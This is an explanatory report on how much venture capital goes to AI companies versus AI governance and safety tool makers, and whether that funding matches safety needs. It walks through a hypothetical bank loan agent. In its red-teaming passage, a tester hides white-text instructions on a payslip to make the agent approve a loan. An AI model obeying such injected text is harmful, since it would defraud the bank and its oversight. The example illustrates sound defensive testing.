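# Venture capital for AI companies and for AI governance tools, and whether funding follows safety needs

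## What are AI governance tools, how does venture capital work, and what counts as a safety need?

Venture capital is money that funds invest in young private companies in return for a share of ownership, which they hope to sell later at a large profit. AI companies now receive more than half of it worldwide, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. AI governance tools are products and services that help an organisation track, test, restrain, document or audit the AI systems it uses. On the narrow counts available, the companies that sell these tools receive well under one per cent of what investors put into AI.

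Some AI governance tools reduce the chance that an AI system will hurt someone. Others mostly produce the paperwork that a regulator or large client expects, and many do both. Investors fund the tools they expect customers to buy. Whether those tools also prevent the most harm depends on how the market works and on what counts as a safety need.

### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a partnership with a fixed life, usually ten years, which the partners can extend by a year or two. The yearbook of the American venture investors' trade association sets out the standard terms (NVCA, 2026). The venture firm, as general partner, picks the companies. Pension funds, university endowments, rich families and state investment funds supply the money as limited partners and stay out of daily decisions. They promise a sum at the start and pay it in instalments, typically over the first three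 to five years, as the firm finds companies to back. The firm takes about 2 per cent of the promised money each year and about 20 per cent of the profit.

A venture fund's age affects what it will invest in. A fund makes its new investments in its first two to four years (NYU Entrepreneurial Institute, 2025), and after that it mostly puts more money into those that are doing well. By year eight, its partners may want to sell the remaining companies quickly.

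A company sells shares in funding rounds. Investors and founders agree on what the company is worth without the new money. In NVCA's example, a fund puts $10 million into a company that both sides value at $40 million. The company is then worth $50 million on paper, and the fund owns a fifth of it. Each later round creates more shares, so existing shareholders own a smaller percentage. A founder who began with the whole company might hold 70 per cent after the first round, 50 after the second and 35 after the third.

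Seed funding pays for a prototype and an initial test of demand. Series A pays for turning a working product into a business with customers, and Series B and later rounds pay for expansion, which in AI often means computing power. The OECD cautions that investors define these stages differently and that some rounds never become public. The meanings of the labels also change over time. The median US company raising seed money in 2025 was valued at $16 million before the investment, which would have suited a healthy Series A a decade earlier.

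In a headline about a startup that "raised $10 million at a $50 million valuation", the $10 million is fairly reliable, more so than the $50 million. The company can spend the $10 million, although in AI some of the largest investors are also suppliers, and part of their money comes back to them as payment for computing. The $50 million is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the number of all shares, but new shares usually carry rights that older ones lack, most importantly the right to recover the investment first if the company is sold for a low price. NVCA cites an estimate by the finance researchers Gornall and Strebulaev that valuations of this kind overstate fair value by about 50 per cent.

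Investors get their cash back at an exit. Of the 1,463 exits NVCA counted in 2025, 1,396 were sales to another company or investor and only 49 were stock market listings. Investors also increasingly sell their shares to one another while the company stays private. If a fund took in $100 million and its exits bring in $300 million, the limited partners get back their $100 million plus about $160 million of the profit, and the firm keeps about $40 million.

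Most of that profit comes from very few companies. Research cited by NVCA on early-stage portfolios found that about a third of investments lose everything, and in a typical successful fund the best one to three investments can return more than all the others together. A partner looking at a startup therefore wants to know whether it could become enormous, because a sound company with a modest market adds little to the fund's returns, however useful its product.

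A funding total records what investors paid for shares in companies that might grow very large. It does not measure how much safety work anyone did. When a cloud company builds a monitoring feature with its own staff, or a bank writes its own tests, there is no funding round and the total does not change.

### What the tools do

There is no agreed list of AI governance tools. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, sorts providers into policy and compliance, technical assessment, auditing, and consulting in its *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026*, and warns that the boundaries may shift. Respan, a vendor, sorts tools by whether they act on a single request, on the organisation, or on behaviour over time.

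A mid-sized European bank might want an AI agent to handle applications for consumer loans. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. This one would read the payslips that applicants upload, look up their accounts and credit records, ask for missing papers, recommend approval or refusal to a loan officer, and send the decision letter. The agent would run on a model that the bank rents from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models.

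The bank's risk department starts with an inventory of every AI system the bank uses, listing each one's owner, its purpose and the data it handles. The department also keeps a risk register, which records what could go wrong with each system and who is responsible for it. Software for this work often searches for "shadow AI" too, meaning AI tools that staff use without permission. At the bank, the software finds two branches where people have been pasting payslips into a public chatbot.

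The bank's compliance staff need proof that it follows the rules. Their software turns laws and standards into a list of controls and gathers evidence for each, such as an approval, a test result or a log. Some of these tools are free. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes an open-source toolkit that links test results to obligations under the European Union's AI Act and to the American government's risk framework for AI. Quality varies. Modulos, which sells such software, advises buyers to ask any vendor to show, for one change in a control, the evidence behind it, who approved it and when. Modulos says a vendor that cannot do this is "selling compliance documents".

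The bank also tests the agent before launch. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. One of them hides an instruction to approve the loan in white text on a payslip, which is called prompt injection. In evaluation, testers run several thousand old applications through the agent and check whether it recommends the right outcome and treats similar applicants alike. New Market Pitch's tracker of investment in the field, *AI Governance Startup Funding 2025-2026*, lists Promptfoo, which sells tests for injected instructions, leaked data and harmful behaviour.

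Monitoring starts once real customers arrive. The software tracks the agent's errors and decisions from week to week and alerts a person when they change. If, for example, the developer updates the model and refusals of self-employed applicants gradually rise, monitoring can catch the trend, but only after the first few dozen refusal letters have gone out.

Runtime enforcement controls an agent's individual actions. It sits between the agent and the bank's systems, stops the agent from opening the account of anyone who has not applied, and holds back any refusal that a loan officer has not signed. Among the companies in New Market Pitch's list, Cyata manages agents' identities and permissions, and Capsule Security monitors and controls what agents do. Red-teaming can also prevent harm if the bank repairs the flaws it finds before launch, so Respan slightly overstates the difference when it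 calls runtime enforcement the only category that "prevents rather than records". The trade publication TechTarget rates inventories, policy mapping and audit evidence as relatively mature, and runtime controls and agent governance as fast-moving and uneven from one vendor to the next.

Interpretability tools suit the bank least. They examine the calculations inside a model to work out why it gave a particular answer. For instance, they might show whether the agent turned someone down for low income or for a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. The bank would very much want to know this, but most of these methods need access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a model over the internet rarely has. The natural buyer is therefore the developer. New Market Pitch has no category for interpretability tools.

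Last, the bank may want a third party to vouch for the agent. In certification, an outside assessor checks the agent against a published standard and issues a certificate that the bank can show to its supervisor or business partners. Insurance covers part of the loss if the agent makes an expensive mistake, which gives the insurer its own reason to inspect the agent first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells certification and insurance together. Both are part of AI assurance, the independent checking that gives others grounds to trust a system.

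The bank does not have to buy any of this from a startup, because established sellers of compliance, cloud and security software offer many of the same functions. New Market Pitch counts only pure-play companies, meaning those with more than 80 per cent of their activity in AI governance, and excludes general cybersecurity and privacy products unless the company clearly ties them to AI. If the bank adds a module from its existing security supplier, the agent may be just as safe, but the purchase will not appear in the venture figures.

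### Need, demand and legal duty

Suppose the bank buys the lot. It does not follow that it has bought what its applicants need.

For decades, health economists have distinguished need from demand. In *Need, demand, supply in health care*, Rodriguez Santana, Mason and colleagues (2021) define need as a person's capacity to benefit from effective care, excluding care known to be poor value. They define demand as the amount of care people use given the benefits they perceive and the costs they face. The two only partly overlap. A person with high blood pressure but no symptoms may need treatment and never ask for it, while someone else may ask for a scan that won't help. A patient who cannot pay also has a need that never becomes effective demand, according to *Handling healthcare workforce planning with care*.

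The same definition applies to AI. A safety need is the amount and kind of safety work whose benefit to everyone affected exceeds its cost, whether or not anyone will pay for it. Those affected include people outside the sale, such as the loan applicants. The work must also be able to help. A grave danger with no known remedy creates no need for a product, but it may well create a need for research. Similarly, Rodriguez Santana and colleagues count a test that only settles a diagnosis as care that a patient can need.

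Customer demand is what an organisation will pay for, and a legal duty is what the law requires it to do from a given date. At the bank, all three differ.

Loan applicants need the check for unfair refusals from the day the agent starts work. The EU's AI Act treats software that judges a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, and requires risk management, data governance and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing their content. The delay does not reduce the harm to applicants whom the agent wrongly turns down in the meantime. Older laws on discrimination and data protection still bind the bank, but with the new duties postponed, it may leave the testing software for next year's budget because it loses little when it turns away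 a good customer.

The forged payslip is the opposite case, because the bank loses its own money if hidden text can get a loan approved. It therefore buys runtime enforcement at once, and would do so even without the AI Act.

Some safety work has no buyer, and no law requires it. For example, dozens of banks may rent the same model, and one flaw in it could skew all their lending in the same week. Banks and borrowers together might gain far more from a study of this risk than it would cost, but no single bank has much reason to pay for one, and this bank's legal duties concern its own agent.

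Demand can also exceed need. The bank might buy a badge because a partner's questionnaire includes a question about one, though the badge doesn't change how the agent behaves. The law can also require more than is needed for safety. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's reform mainly delayed the requirements and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. On that view, some of what the bank will have to do in December 2027 is not worth the cost.

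### Level, direction and response

"Funding follows safety needs" could mean that there is enough funding, that it goes to the most serious risks, or that it rises when risks rise. Each claim requires different evidence.

The level test concerns the total amount of funding. The present level would seem adequate if teams with a proven way of reducing some harm regularly found money and further spending bought little extra safety, and too low if effective remedies went unused for lack of funds. The ratio of governance funding to AI funding cannot settle the question alone, because nobody has established the right ratio. A low figure from one kind of funder cannot settle it either, because others may fund the same work. For example, a British public research programme spent less on cancer and heart disease than their share of illness would suggest, but *National Institute for Health Research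 (NIHR) Health Technology Assessment (HTA) Programme* points to the large charities that already pay for research on both.

The direction test can use a method from medicine. *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* compared each disease's share of the world's research papers with its share of the healthy years that people lose to illness, disability and early death. Cancers and neurological disorders got more research than their burden would suggest, while cardiovascular disease and respiratory infections got less. The equivalent for AI is to sort funded companies by the risks they address and compare the funding for each risk with a ranking of those risks. Funding matches need well if large sums go to work that can reduce severe and widespread harms, and poorly if the money is concentrated on harms to the buyer while worse harms to other people get little.

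AI has no counterpart to the count of lost healthy years, so expert rankings have to be used instead. Severity is only a rough guide to need, because some problems are easier to make progress on than others. Even with good data, estimates of how closely funding follows need can vary widely. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, examined 46 diseases and found that burden explained 29 per cent of the variation in spending by the US government's main funder of medical research. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, examined 27 conditions using several measures of burden and found that it explained less than 3 per cent. If AI companies are sorted by risk, the results will probably depend partly on the choice of categories.

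The response test measures whether funding changes as needs change, and a funder can do tolerably on direction and still fail it. Ballreich and colleagues found that between 2008 and 2019, diseases whose burden grew faster hardly gained more funding than the rest (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). A disease's funding in 2008 explained 88 per cent of the variation in its funding in 2019. Drug use disorders grew by 58 per cent as a share of the national burden and their funding rose by 25 per cent, while the share of Alzheimer's disease and other dementias grew by 4 per cent and their funding more than quadrupled.

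AI funding would follow safety needs if money for a particular safeguard rose after a new capability or a serious incident raised the risk, even when neither the law nor the buyers' own losses had changed. It would not if funding changed only with legal deadlines or general enthusiasm for AI, as when governance funding doubles in a year when all AI funding doubles.

Timing makes it hard to compare funding with safety needs. In *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* (2022), Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues likewise looked separately at one point in time and at change over time, but they could not determine how long research takes to produce benefits or account for other funders' spending. Venture rounds take months to arrange and funds choose their investments over several years, so one year of flat funding after an incident is weak evidence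 that funding doesn't follow safety needs.

The postponement of the AI Act's deadline for high-risk systems makes it easier than in most cases to tell whether investors follow legal duties or safety needs. In the summer of 2026, the deadline moved back sixteen months, while the systems kept operating as before. If investors then lost interest in compliance software but kept funding runtime enforcement, and nothing else affected compliance software at the time, they had been following the legal duty.

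## How much money do AI companies and governance tool companies each raise?

Investors put between $259 billion and $345 billion into AI companies in 2025, depending on the database. Companies that sell AI governance tools raised a few hundred million dollars. The AI totals come from large commercial databases that use different definitions of an AI company and an investment. The detailed governance totals come from one market research company, New Market Pitch, whose lists are inconsistent about which companies belong.

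### AI companies in 2025

AI firms raised $258.7 billion of venture capital in 2025, according to the OECD, or 61 per cent of the $427.1 billion that all companies raised. In 2022 the share was 30 per cent. The OECD uses data from Preqin, a British firm that sells data on private investment, and identifies AI firms using Preqin's categories and an automated keyword search of company descriptions.

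The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) gives a larger figure of $344.7 billion for private investment in AI in 2025, using data from Quid, another commercial database. This figure includes private equity as well as venture capital, and covers only companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. Stanford HAI also publishes a figure of $581.7 billion, which adds minority stakes, stock market offerings and $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions. Most of the money in mergers and acquisitions goes to a company's previous owners, and little of it pays for new work.

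Private equity may explain part of the $86 billion gap between the two main totals, but not all of it, because in 2021 the OECD's total was the larger one. The OECD counted $257.3 billion of venture capital going to AI firms that year, while Stanford HAI counted $145.4 billion of private investment of all kinds. The OECD's keyword search may include companies for which AI was one feature among many, and the 2021 boom produced plenty of those. The two series also show very different trends. In the OECD's figures, AI investment halved after 2021 and had only just recovered by 2025, while in Stanford HAI's it was more than twice as large in 2025 as in 2021.

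The OECD and Stanford HAI differ most on generative AI, meaning companies whose main product creates text, images, code or other content. The OECD reports $35.3 billion for 2025, while Stanford HAI reports $170.9 billion, nearly five times as much. Much of the gap seems to come from how the OECD classifies companies. It says its IT infrastructure and hosting category, which received $109.3 billion in 2025, includes direct investments in Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, all of which develop generative models. The OECD does not say that it excludes these investments from its generative AI total, but the total is hard to explain otherwise. OpenAI's March 2025 funding round, which Stanford HAI lists at $40 billion, is larger than the OECD's entire generative AI total for that year.

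Differences in how companies are classified don't fully explain the gap. Moving the OECD's entire infrastructure category to generative AI, including companies such as Databricks that are doubtful fits at best, would raise the generative total to $144.6 billion, still $26 billion below Stanford HAI's. The rest of the gap presumably comes from private equity and differences between the databases. The OECD's generative figure is the wrong one to use for measuring how much money the leading AI developers attract.

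Other trackers disagree about AI's share of venture capital even more than about the total. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook: AI dominates global venture capital* (2026) reports that PitchBook, a private-markets data company, put worldwide venture capital at $512 billion in 2025, with more than half going to AI. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI's share that year at "more than a quarter." The gap is too large to come from a few missing deals, so Bain must be using a much narrower definition of an AI company.

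### The first nine months of 2026

Investors put $510 billion into startups of all kinds in the first half of 2026, more than the $440 billion they invested in all of 2025, according to the market intelligence company Crunchbase (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*).

Crunchbase's AI funding figures for the year have to be pieced together from press coverage. AI companies raised $242 billion in the first quarter, about 80 per cent of all venture funding (Digital Applied, 2026). In the second quarter they raised at least $143 billion, based on Riley's report that they took more than 70 per cent of $205 billion. *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that they raised $102 billion of the $159 billion invested in the third quarter, or 64 per cent. AI companies therefore raised at least $487 billion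 over the nine months.

*Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) cites a separate count for the United States by PitchBook and NVCA. In that count, AI took 82.7 per cent of the $515.8 billion that American startups raised through September, or about $427 billion. If both counts are right, American companies took nearly nine tenths of the world's AI funding. That is higher than the three quarters the OECD found for 2025, but not implausible in a year when OpenAI and Anthropic raised so much.

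Nine-month totals for all venture capital, which don't depend on what counts as AI, differ by at most about 9 per cent. Crunchbase's three quarterly figures, as first published, add up to $669 billion, while Dominguez gives $698 billion. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported $560.4 billion for the first half, and Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) gives KPMG's third-quarter figure of $170.9 billion, for a total of about $731 billion.

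Estimates disagree partly because databases keep adding deals after the fact. In July, Crunchbase put second-quarter funding at $205 billion. In October, it described the third quarter's $159 billion as a fall of 25 per cent, which implies that its second-quarter figure had grown to about $212 billion. The OECD warns that late additions are especially common for small deals. A few of them hardly affect a total in the hundreds of billions, but they can noticeably change the total for governance tool companies, whose rounds are mostly small.

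### A few enormous rounds

OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, 43 per cent of all startup funding worldwide. Funding trackers agree on rounds of this size. KPMG lists $122 billion for OpenAI and $30.6 billion for Anthropic in the first quarter, and Riley reports another $65 billion for Anthropic in the second. These total $217.6 billion, close to Crunchbase's figure of $217 billion.

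In the United States, funding was even more concentrated in the first quarter. Five companies raised $195.6 billion (PitchBook, 2026), which was 73 per cent of the $267.2 billion total reported in GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*. Five venture firms also received 73.1 per cent of the new money that limited partners committed to funds that quarter, so a small number of firms will also decide where much of the venture capital goes over the next few years.

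Funding was somewhat less concentrated in the third quarter. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, and together they accounted for about a third of all funding, according to International Business Times. In the second quarter, 16 such companies raised 53 per cent of the total. Databricks and Safe Superintelligence raised the most in the third quarter, at $5 billion each.

The same pattern existed in 2025 at a smaller scale. The OECD found that deals above $100 million made up 73 per cent of the value of AI venture investment, and deals above $1 billion made up almost half. The five largest deals totalled nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of all AI venture investment. Stanford HAI counted 5,505 investments in AI companies that year, of which 28 exceeded $1 billion and 4,464 were below $50 million.

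The annual total for AI funding depends heavily on when a handful of large deals close. If OpenAI had closed its $122 billion round a few months earlier, the surge in funding would have appeared in 2025. The typical AI deal is much smaller. In the OECD's data, the mean AI deal in 2025 was $35.8 million, but the median was $5 million.

### Where governance sits in the standard figures

None of these totals shows how much of the money went to governance. Stanford HAI comes closest, because it divides private AI investment into 25 areas and one has "governance" in its name, but that area also includes AI infrastructure, models and research. It was the largest area in 2025, with $143.2 billion, followed by data management and processing, with $31.6 billion.

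The $143.2 billion category combines several priorities, so Stanford HAI advises reading its growth as a sign of investment in the foundations of AI, not as a precise measure of any one part, such as AI governance. Funding for frontier developers is the most likely explanation for the category's size. If the category includes both OpenAI's $40 billion and Anthropic's $13 billion rounds from 2025, those two rounds make up more than a third of the total.

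Subtracting the other categories from the total wouldn't give the governance figure either, because a company that controls what AI agents may do could just as easily be counted under "AI agents", which raised $8.0 billion, or under cybersecurity and data protection, which raised $8.4 billion.

The OECD sorts AI firms by industry, and the industries it discusses are infrastructure, vehicles and healthcare. Press coverage of Crunchbase's figures separates out frontier labs, data centres, robotics and defence. The OECD also suggests a future study of whether investors consider trustworthiness when they choose AI companies. That study would be useful, but it would not show how much the makers of governance tools raise.

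### The narrow counts

The remaining sources are specialist lists, such as those from New Market Pitch, which sells research on new markets to founders and investors. Its free pages advertise the paid version, so it has some interest in making a market look active. But it publishes every round it counts, with the amount, so readers can add up the amounts and compare one list with another.

Its June 2026 list covers July 2025 to 8 June 2026 and contains 25 rounds by 23 companies, worth $479.0 million. Each company must be pure-play and must have sold at least $300,000 of shares in a round that it or the press made public. Grants and loans don't count. The median round was $15.0 million. Twenty of the 25 rounds were seed or Series A, and three were at later stages. The largest round, one of those three, was $100 million for Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems and agents. That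 round made up a fifth of the total.

July 2025 alone accounted for $173.9 million of the money, because Noma and four other companies happened to announce their rounds that month. With so few rounds, comparisons between months or quarters are nearly useless. The list also ends before the summer's postponement of the EU's rules for high-risk systems, so it can't be used to tell whether investors then became less interested in compliance software.

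The median funding round for governance companies is three times the OECD's median for AI companies generally. This comparison slightly overstates the size of governance rounds, since New Market Pitch excludes the smallest rounds and probably misses others, but it suggests that a governance startup that finds investors raises a fairly normal amount. The sector's total is low because few such companies raise money in a year, and none raises billions.

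New Market Pitch keeps a separate list for AI safety companies. Its *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* reports that these companies raised about $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first four months of 2026. The list covers companies that measure, monitor, harden or govern AI systems, including those that work on interpretability. It excludes frontier developers, however much they spend on safety, so Safe Superintelligence's $5 billion would not count.

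Only nine rounds make up the 2026 figure, and three of them account for 81.5 per cent of it. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, raised $150 million. WitnessAI, which monitors and controls companies' use of AI, raised $58 million. LMArena, which ranks AI models by asking people which answers they prefer, raised $150 million. LMArena does evaluate models, but a model that people prefer is not necessarily safe. Excluding LMArena, which also raised $100 million in 2025, reduces the 2026 total to $289 million and the 2025 total to $526 million.

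The safety and governance totals also overlap, so adding them together would count some funding twice. Both include WitnessAI, JetStream Security, Fiddler AI, OpenBox AI and AIM Intelligence, which together raised $134 million in early 2026.

### Checking the lists against each other

The rows in each list add up to the stated totals, but two of them are inconsistent with each other. A month before the June list, New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI governance market?* (2026) reported that governance companies had raised $337.6 million so far in 2026. The 2026 rows in the June list add up to only $185.8 million, although that list covers five more weeks.

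| List | Period | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, May 2026 (New Market Pitch) | July to December 2025 | 11 | $136.6 million |
| Governance, June 2026 (New Market Pitch) | July to December 2025 | 16 | $293.2 million |
| Governance, May 2026 (New Market Pitch) | January to April 2026 | 13 | $337.6 million |
| Governance, June 2026 (New Market Pitch) | January to 8 June 2026 | 9 | $185.8 million |

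The difference in 2026 comes entirely from which companies each list includes. Six rounds, worth $132.6 million, are on both lists. Another seven, worth $205 million, are only on the May list. The largest of these is $80 million for Braintrust, whose software tests and monitors AI products. Two rounds by Guild.ai, which sells controls for AI agents, total $44 million, and Fiddler AI raised $30 million. The June list adds a small round from April and two rounds announced after the May list was finished. Both pages describe nearly the same rules for inclusion, and neither the rules nor the companies' products explain the change.

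The June list is the longer one for the second half of 2025, mainly because of Noma Security. In May, the seller wrote that no governance company had raised more than $50 million in 2025 and that none had yet raised $100 million. In June, the seller's table had Noma's $100 million round from July 2025 at the top. The May list did include Noma's earlier $32 million round, from November 2024. Braintrust is also listed inconsistently. Of its 2024 and 2026 rounds, the safety list includes only the first and the May governance list only the second.

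These choices are enough to reverse the trend. New Market Pitch's May list shows more funding in four months of 2026 than in all of 2025, while its June list shows the monthly average falling from about $49 million in late 2025 to about $35 million in 2026.

Governance companies probably raised between $258 million and $695 million from July 2025 to early June 2026, plus whatever they did not announce. The lower figure covers the 16 rounds that appear on both governance lists, and the higher figure covers the 33 rounds that appear on at least one. The order of magnitude is reasonably certain, but it is unclear whether funding is rising or falling.

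The safety figures also depend on which companies are counted. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, a second list of safety deals, has quarterly figures for 2025 that add up to $543.9 million, compared with $626 million in the first list. It leaves out LMArena's $100 million and $80 million for Irregular, which tests frontier models for misuse in cyberattacks. It adds companies such as Keycard, which manages the identities of AI agents, and GetReal Security, which detects deepfakes. Its total for the first quarter of 2026 is $273 million, compared with $432 million in the first list, mostly because it omits Goodfire.

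Such comparisons can depend heavily on the cutoff date. The seller writes that safety companies raised $96 million "through May 2025" and $439 million through May 2026, a more than fourfold rise, but both figures stop at the end of April. Its own table lists three more rounds in May 2025, including LMArena's, which bring the earlier total to $214.5 million. The fourfold rise is correct for January to April, but adding a single large round from May 2025 to the earlier total would more than halve the multiple.

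New Market Pitch's lists also differ in smaller details. Noma Security is listed under the Middle East on one, Asia-Pacific on another and North America on a third, so the regional shares are best ignored. But when a round appears on several lists, its size is the same apart from rounding, and New Market Pitch says it took each amount from a company announcement, a press release or an established news outlet. This consistency is some reassurance, though it is weaker evidence than a match with another compiler's figures would be.

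The investment firm Paladin Capital Group commissioned a study of "safety tech" from the consultancy PUBLIC, with help from the research firm Perspective Economics. The term covers products that protect people who use technology, including age checks and online content moderation as well as AI. According to Paladin's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025*, the sector raised $1.1 billion that year, up from $792 million in 2024. Its largest category was "AI Safety, Security and Assurance", which raised more than $927 million.

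Paladin does not make clear whether the $927 million covers only 2025. If it does, it is about 50% more than New Market Pitch's $626 million for safety companies, and it leaves only about $170 million for every other kind of safety tech. That seems low, given that several countries had just made age checks compulsory and that identity and age assurance was the third-largest category. A longer period would fit better, and would bring the yearly figure closer to New Market Pitch's. Paladin also invests in AI and security companies, which gives it a reason to prefer a broad definition.

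## How wide is the gap under different definitions?

About $2 of every $1,000 that investors put into AI in 2025 went to companies that sell AI safety products. This estimate uses New Market Pitch's total of $626 million for safety companies. The exact share depends on which total for AI investment is used.

| AI total for 2025 | Amount | Safety companies' $626 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, venture capital (OECD) | $258.7 billion | 0.24% |
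| All AI, private investment (Stanford HAI) | $344.7 billion | 0.18% |
| Generative AI, private investment (Stanford HAI) | $170.9 billion | 0.37% |
| Generative AI, venture capital (OECD) | $35.3 billion | 1.8% |

The first two rows compare safety companies with everything classed as AI in the databases, including driverless cars, drug discovery and data centres. Stanford HAI's total is the closer match, because New Market Pitch also counts share sales that did not involve a venture fund. One example is Airia's $100 million raise in September 2025, which New Market Pitch describes as "founder-backed" and which made up about a sixth of the year's safety total. The fairest single figure for AI as a whole is therefore 0.18 per cent.

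The third row divides safety investment by generative AI investment alone, because most of the companies on the safety list sell controls for chatbots, language models and agents, and have little to offer a maker of driverless cars. Investment in the controls is roughly 0.37 per cent of investment in the systems they control, which is still a small share.

The 1.8 per cent in the last row is best ignored, because the OECD's total for generative AI appears to leave out several of the largest model developers.

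The $626 million is uncertain too. New Market Pitch's funding table omits a $50 million round that Goodfire raised in April 2025, although the company's startup ranking, *AI Safety* (2026), mentions it. Adding that round would raise the share of Stanford HAI's total to 0.20 per cent, while removing LMArena, which ranks models by popularity, would lower it to 0.15 per cent. Using New Market Pitch's other list of safety deals would make the share 0.16 per cent. Even Paladin's much broader $927 million, if all of it belongs to 2025, is only 0.36 per cent of the smaller of the two totals for all AI.

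The share is even lower for governance tools alone. New Market Pitch counted $479.0 million in funding for governance companies from July 2025 to early June 2026. AI companies raised about $45 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Crunchbase data reported by Reuters, and at least $385 billion in the first half of 2026. Governance companies therefore received at most 0.11 per cent of AI funding, and the share would be lower if the total included the last quarter of 2025. Counting every company on either of the seller's two governance lists raises the maximum to 0.16 per cent.

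### Do developers with a safety mission count?

The share can be much larger if "AI safety" includes companies that build frontier models. NeuronFeed's *Best AI Safety Tools* (2026), a page in an online startup directory, reports that AI safety companies raised $19.0 billion in 2025. That is 7 per cent of the OECD's AI total, or thirty times the share in the first row of the table.

Almost all of this money went to two companies. Anthropic's September round accounts for $13 billion. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $2 billion, according to PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*. The remaining $4 billion must also be mostly Anthropic's, because the directory's twelve smaller companies with a listed amount have raised only about $106 million combined since they were founded. NeuronFeed's list also includes Pano AI,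 which uses AI to detect wildfires and does not work on AI safety.

New Market Pitch uses both definitions. It ranks Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence at the top of its list of AI safety startups but excludes frontier developers from its funding count.

There is a reasonable case for including Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe, and only a company that trains models can do some safety work, such as studying a model's internal calculations and changing how it behaves before anyone uses it. A developer's improvement also reaches all its customers at once, while a tool company has to find customers one by one. The case for Safe Superintelligence is in one way stronger, because it has no product on sale and says its only goal is safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

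The main argument against including them is that most of a frontier developer's money pays for training and running more capable models. Those models may be safer than a competitor's, but they are also part of the reason safety work is needed. If all the money counted as safety funding, a faster race to build powerful AI would look like a growing commitment to safety.

This has already happened in NeuronFeed's figures, where two Anthropic rounds account for $95 billion of the $96.2 billion safety total for 2026. AI companies raised $495.5 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to data from the research firm CB Insights in *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. Under NeuronFeed's definition, safety's share of AI funding rose from 7 per cent to 19 per cent in a year, mainly because investors put more money into Anthropic.

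A founding mission is also a poor way to decide which companies count as "safety" companies. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and including the $132 billion it raised in the same nine months would bring the "safety" share to 46 per cent. Safe Superintelligence's mission is not enough to classify it either, because outsiders cannot see how it divides its money between making AI more capable and making it safe.

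A middle option is to count only what each developer spends on safety. A safety researcher at OpenAI then counts the same as one at Anthropic, regardless of either company's founding mission. This is the best approach for measuring total safety effort, but funding databases record what companies raise, not how they spend it, so analysts have to assume what share goes to safety.

If AI developers spent even a small share of their funding on safety, total safety funding would be much larger. In 2025, OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, Anthropic $13 billion and xAI $5.3 billion, while Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI raised about $2 billion each. These seven rounds total $66.3 billion. Spending 1 per cent of that on safety would provide $663 million, slightly more than all 25 companies on New Market Pitch's list raised that year. If the developers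 spent 5 per cent, safety work inside and outside them would together amount to 1.1 per cent of private AI investment.

So the share of AI funding that goes to safety work may be several times higher than 0.18 per cent. But a developer's safety team works for the company whose models it checks, so it cannot provide the independent testing that AI assurance requires. Leaving developers out gives a better measure of how much investors spend on governance tools and outside checks.

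### Does computing power explain the gap?

Comparing dollars may be unfair because training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of computing power, while a few dozen engineers can write a program that checks what an agent is allowed to do, and their company can sell it to thousands of customers. Even if every business bought all the safety software it needed, investors would probably still put far more into models than into safety companies.

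The number of funding rounds offers a partial check on this objection, because a round counts once whatever its size. Stanford HAI knew the amounts of 5,181 private investments in AI in 2025. New Market Pitch's 25 safety rounds equal 0.48 per cent of that number. The average safety round was $25 million, compared with $66.5 million for AI as a whole, or 38 per cent as much. Multiplying the two gives the share of money:

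0.48% × 0.38 = 0.18%

If the average safety round had been as large as the average AI round, safety companies would still have received only 0.48 per cent of the money. The larger size of AI rounds therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.7 of the gap. The rest exists because few safety companies raised money.

The typical round for safety companies, like that for governance companies, is not small. The median safety round in 2025 was $9 million, compared with $5 million for AI companies generally, though the safety list leaves out the smallest rounds.

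Another way to correct for computing costs is to remove the most expensive businesses. Excluding IT infrastructure, where the OECD puts several model developers, lowers its AI total to $149.4 billion and raises the safety share to 0.42 per cent. Excluding every deal above $100 million leaves about $70 billion and a safety share of 0.9 per cent. That cutoff favours safety companies, because three of their rounds were for exactly $100 million and are still counted. Without those three, the share is 0.47 per cent.

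Computing costs therefore explain part of the gap, but safety companies still receive less than 1 per cent after each correction. Incomplete records could affect the result as much as any of these corrections. If New Market Pitch missed half of all safety rounds, for instance, safety companies would account for close to 1 per cent of AI rounds.

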